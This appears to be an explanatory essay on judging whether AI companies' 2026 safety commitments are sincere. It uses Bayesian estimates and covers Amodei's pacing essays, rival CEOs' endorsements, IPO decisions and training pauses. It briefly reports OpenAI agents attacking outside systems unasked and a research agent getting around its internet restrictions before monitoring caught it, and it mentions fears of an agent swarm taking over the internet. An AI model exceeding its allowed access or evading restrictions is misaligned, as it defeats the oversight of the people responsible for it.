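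Observers can also look at what an actor does when its incentives reverse, as banks' incentives did after 2024. The reversal has to last, because an indifferent company may keep an unprofitable promise for a year if it expects the reward to return.

Conduct that an actor believes nobody will see is less likely to be for show. Internal documents that a court releases can show what managers said to one another about a public promise. But lawyers choose which documents to put before a court, usually to help one side, and executives who expect lawsuits write with future readers in mind. A memo may also reflect only one department's opinion.

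If a company lobbies against its own stated aims, that is strong evidence that it does not hold them. Suppose 5% of companies that care about safety and 50% of indifferent ones would quietly lobby against a safety law they praise in public. If a company is initially equally likely to be either kind, finding that it lobbies against the law lowers the probability that it cares to 9%. Finding that it does not lobby against the law raises the probability to only 66%, because half of the indifferent companies don't either, perhaps because they expect to profit from the law or their trade association lobbies for them.

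Finally, an actor may make a costlier commitment than its audience requires. Suppose the steelmaker's customers would accept a target that its directors can amend, but the steelmaker adopts one that the directors cannot amend. An indifferent firm has no reason to do this, unless a lender offers better terms for the stricter target.

### The calls of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for AI companies to slow down (Amodei 2026). His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

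Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Of these, Anthropic promised to take only the first on its own. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training.

The heads of rival companies endorsed the essay within hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it "the right path forward" at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

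These four endorsements are not independent signs that AI companies care about safety. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Once two of the companies had spoken, a rival indifferent to safety also risked looking reckless if it kept quiet. The companies had also seen the same alarming incidents, so even sincere endorsements would have come at around the same time. Musk's endorsement may be slightly more informative than the others because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But any company that is behind has something to gain when the leaders slow down.

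Several types of company could have made the call, and they would behave differently if circumstances changed.

| Type of company | Why it would call for joint slowing | If rivals refuse | If public attention fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly committed to reducing the danger | A common rule does more than one company's restraint | It slows down alone if that would help at all | It keeps pressing for a rule |
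| Weakly committed | The same, and a common rule protects its sales | It takes smaller steps alone | It keeps pressing, unless this becomes expensive |
| Wants to keep its lead | A common limit holds back companies that are catching up | It continues at full speed | It keeps pressing for rules that suit it |
| Wants to avoid a harsher law | Voluntary restraint weakens the case for a ban | It continues at full speed | It drops the subject |

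### The suspicion of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) reports that David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could freeze their lead in place. Amodei's essay gives them some support, since he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a caring company would have said the same to win over its rivals and a government worried about China.

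Late on the day of the essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

The dare is a fair test only if a caring company would slow down alone, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models companies that compete for commercial leadership but share the risk of catastrophe. With illustrative figures, three racing companies pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, whereas under a common rule they would take 69 months. If only one company holds back, the race does not slow, because each of the others still gains as much from speeding up.

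Suppose that only 20% of caring companies would slow down alone, along with 5% of indifferent ones. If we start with a 50% chance that a company cares, that chance rises to 80% if it slows down and falls only to 46% if it doesn't. Sacks's test could therefore provide good evidence that a company cares, but only weak evidence that it doesn't.

Gan's model suggests another way to test whether a company wants to keep its lead. If every company published its findings about new capabilities at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. A company that cared only about slowing the race should be willing to consider this, while one that wanted to protect its lead would insist on a rule that let it keep its findings secret. In practice, a company with no wish to protect its lead might also refuse to publish, because its findings could help criminals or a hostile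 government.

### Warnings from before the companies existed

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) responds to the suspicion that AI companies' warnings about their technology are a scheme to raise share prices, distract from other harms or capture regulators. Alexander calls all these stories "clearly false" for three main reasons: experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the supposed schemes would be very stupid.

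Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. This makes it more plausible that a company's leader would sincerely hold such a view, but it is weak evidence of what any particular leader wants.

Amodei's early statements are stronger evidence of his goals. He took part in a long discussion about the dangers of superintelligent AI in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped to get competing organisations to cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who presented OpenAI's executives with a plan for a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body.

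Hedley's plan resembles the second and third steps of the 2026 essay, so Amodei probably favoured something similar years before Anthropic had a lead to protect. The presentation was also internal. Still, these records do not rule out every selfish motive, because OpenAI was then small compared with Google and a pact could have served its interests too.

Alexander's evidence also doesn't explain the timing or details of the 2026 proposal. Someone who has feared AI since 2013 may still choose the moment that best suits his company and prefer the safety rules his rivals would find hardest to follow. The evidence counts heavily against the idea that Amodei invented his fear, but less so against the idea that Anthropic's interests shaped what he asked for.

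Alexander also mentions people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic four days before Amodei's essay appeared, probably giving up millions. These sacrifices are good evidence of what the two men believed, but weaker evidence of what their colleagues who stayed believe, since the most worried employees have the most reason to leave.

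Olson reports that the suggestion of a pause caused global markets to dip the following Monday, which also counts against the theory that the warnings were meant to advertise the product. *The real reason not to IPO* (Albergotti, 2026) also rejects the claim, popular with some people in Silicon Valley and Washington, that the warnings were part of a coordinated "psyop".

### Sincere, and good for business

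The technology investor Gavin Baker thought that Amodei was surely sincere and that his proposals would also benefit Anthropic in the long term. Both can be true, though many arguments about the essay treat them as rival explanations. As with DuPont and the ozone layer, an observer can tell the two motives apart only when safety and profit favour different actions.

Experts quoted by the Associated Press saw a similar mixture. They thought the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

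Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to his commercial ambitions, remarking that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf's main argument, which does not depend on Amodei's motives, is that an industry should not design its own regulation because large sums of money will warp even its leaders' good intentions.

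Karpf's example is the plan for embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, work inside banks because the government requires it. If AI companies or their investors pay the evaluators well, the evaluators depend on the people they are checking. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen.

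Someone could be 95% sure that Amodei wants to reduce the danger and still agree with Karpf, just as a family near a steelworks may want an enforceable limit even if they trust its manager. Amodei did ask governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, so he was not relying on goodwill alone. The disagreement is mostly about who should write the requirements and who should be able to enforce them.

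### OpenAI's delayed listing and its pause

On 11 September Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given everything happening with safety, and said the company needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

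Delaying a listing could be expensive for a company that needs capital, which would make the delay a costly signal. But the New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027. A main consideration then was that SpaceX's shares had jumped after its listing and then fallen sharply. Markets were still unsettled in September.

OpenAI may also have expected a better price later. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the company's finance chief said sales to businesses grew by 32% between June and July. Concern for safety may have made a likely delay certain, but if OpenAI had been indifferent to safety, it would quite possibly have waited too, and would have had every reason to cite safety.

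Nine days after the interview, one of OpenAI's research agents got around the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. The Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) says the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and announced the pause on 25 September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the pause ended on 1 October.

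The pause was OpenAI's second in three months. ChatGPT and the service that OpenAI sells to software developers kept running, so in the short term the company lost mainly research time. A company that cared only about profit might also have stopped for eleven days after a breach to find the fault and limit its legal liability, particularly when Congress was threatening a crackdown and Sacks's challenge was recent.

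OpenAI also said that it would abandon the training run and begin a new one with more measures to keep the model from straying from its task. It may have chosen the more expensive commitment, since it had already blocked the route the agent had used and might have resumed the old run. But it may instead have restarted for ordinary engineering reasons, having concluded that the old run would produce an unreliable model. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how much work OpenAI threw away and whether its engineers had expected to use it.

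Altman made one statement that an observer can compare with OpenAI's later conduct. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. If OpenAI does nothing, it therefore cannot easily blame the lack of either.

### Anthropic's listing and its delay

Anthropic went ahead with its own listing and filed the public documents on 26 October. Critics could reasonably ask why someone who feared a catastrophe within a year would take on shareholders who expect growth. Amodei answers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic can improve the whole industry's practices by example, and can do so better from the lead. Staying in the lead takes money. The argument is coherent, but it would justify almost anything that made Anthropic richer, so the listing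 remains some evidence against a strong commitment.

The share structure in Anthropic's filing limits what new shareholders can do. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (2026), a trust whose members may not directly hold the company's stock elects most of the board, and a single share held through a company of the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. This could protect a safety decision from investors who want faster growth, but it also keeps the founders in power, which founders with no interest in safety often want. Still, the structure makes the founders' goals a better guide to what Anthropic will do, because the founders can overrule other shareholders.

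On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly meant to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, and that no security incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it.

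This is the kind of unilateral slowdown that Sacks had demanded, although Anthropic did not stop its other work. Less flattering explanations are possible, since a company has commercial reasons to protect its weights from theft, and training runs can start late because chips or software are not ready. Outsiders do not know the original schedule, so they have to rely on Anthropic to say how long the delay was and why it happened. Anthropic's internal schedules from the summer would be better evidence than the essay.

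Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models. Amodei called the wait experimental. Outsiders would struggle to detect a breach without help from the evaluators inside the company.

The second essay offers preliminary evidence on the lobbying test. Amodei opposed a federal law that would broadly stop states from making their own AI rules, as well as any weakening of companies' legal liability for harm. A company seeking regulatory capture would more often want one lenient national law and protection from lawsuits. However, a large company can comply with fifty sets of state rules more easily than a small one, and its lobbyists' private requests matter more than its chief executive's writing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei on both points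 but had reservations about his account of Anthropic's record, writing that the company only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wanted much more. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development and an international agreement, and that companies should pause their research as soon as possible. Amodei wrote that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable. Whether this suggests that Amodei does not care about the risk depends on what a caring person with his beliefs would do, even for a reader who shares Lifland's view. Amodei says he believes that safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. His position at Anthropic may have influenced those beliefs, as the debaters' assigned sides influenced theirs.

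### One set of estimates for Anthropic

The table shows how an observer might combine some of this evidence, using the same three types and starting estimates as for the steelmaker. A strongly committed Anthropic would accept heavy losses to reduce the danger, and a weakly committed one would accept only small losses. The first three columns of figures give invented probabilities that each type would have behaved as Anthropic and Amodei did, given the behaviour in the earlier rows.

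| Evidence | Strongly committed | Weakly committed | Indifferent | Estimates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's warnings since 2013 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 31%, 62%, 8% |
| The call of September 2026 | 90% | 90% | 60% | 32%, 63%, 5% |
| Going ahead with the listing | 50% | 80% | 95% | 22%, 71%, 7% |
| The six-week delay | 70% | 50% | 20% | 30%, 68%, 3% |

With these figures, the chance that Anthropic is indifferent falls from 25% to about 3%, while the chance that it is strongly committed rises only from 25% to 30%. The September essay changes the estimates least, although it received the most attention.

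A sceptic might think that an indifferent founder was just as likely to have given the early warnings, because talk of danger attracted talented people and donors even then, and that all three types were equally likely to delay the model for ordinary technical reasons. Removing those two rows leaves an 18% chance of strong commitment, 59% of weak commitment and 23% of indifference. She and the first observer disagree sharply about whether Anthropic is indifferent, but both think weak commitment is most likely. To settle this, they would have to investigate what people like Amodei stood to gain from such warnings in 2013 and why the training run started late.

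### A proposed limit and a reply

Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

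OpenAI may have proposed this because it wants a limit that everyone can check. It may also have wanted some credit for caution, or a standard that would restrict its rivals more than itself. OpenAI gave up little by proposing it, since nothing binds the company until others agree.

In an interview with the New Yorker that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that Brockman privately responded to the 2017 plan for a coalition by repeatedly asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. If this is accurate, it is slight evidence against the idea that Brockman has long wanted companies to cooperate. But the account comes from one participant, years after the event, and Brockman may have changed his mind as the systems became more dangerous.

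Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. His objections are technically plausible, and any score becomes less reliable once companies have much to gain from it. But a company that expected to reach the limit before its rivals would have raised the same objections, and Anthropic gave up almost nothing by offering to collaborate.

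Publishing the figures is somewhat better evidence of good faith, because it gives competitors information and lets outsiders check part of the argument. Each company could give stronger evidence by accepting a limit that it would reach before its competitors do.

### When rivals discount true warnings

Rival companies also have to judge one another's warnings, knowing that a company that issues a warning may gain if the others slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines two competing laboratories. Each has a private system for detecting danger, and decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. If a laboratory suspects its rival of exaggerating, even true evidence of imminent danger may not persuade it to act.

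A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous, and would slow down only if the chance were above 50%. Its rival would issue a warning 95% of the time if the danger were real, and 50% of the time if it were not, in the hope of gaining ground. The chance of danger after a warning is then

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.19 / 0.59 ≈ 32%.

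The laboratory carries on even if this warning is true and its rival is sincere. If it could check the evidence and expose 80% of the false warnings, false warnings would get through only 10% of the time, and a warning that passed the check would have a 70% chance of being true.

The ICML model has two main results. One is a "hysteresis trap", in which laboratories fear losing their place in the race and so set their risk threshold for acting too high. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. The other is that a laboratory can undermine trust in the evidence that laboratories share by disclosing evidence selectively to make a danger look worse. A warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify it themselves.

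Selective disclosure is a practical problem for AI companies. Amodei admitted that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) takes this as a concession that a long report may be incomplete. Embedded evaluators could help by seeing what the company leaves out, but competitors have to trust them too. Olson reports that critics consider METR, the group Amodei suggested, unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors because of METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

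A drawback of verifiable warnings is that they can speed up rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that can warn of a dangerous capability only after it has verifiable evidence of one. The evidence proves the danger, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, and a worried rival may make its next research investment sooner. Rewarding laboratories for reporting produces more warnings, but in some conditions it also makes each warning more likely to speed up the rival.

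A laboratory that cares about safety might therefore keep a true warning from the public, and an observer would be wrong to take its silence for indifference. In the model, letting the laboratory warn a narrower audience confidentially can greatly reduce how often a warning prompts a rival to speed up. But a confidential warning does little for the laboratory's reputation, and outsiders trying to judge its goals may never learn that it gave one.
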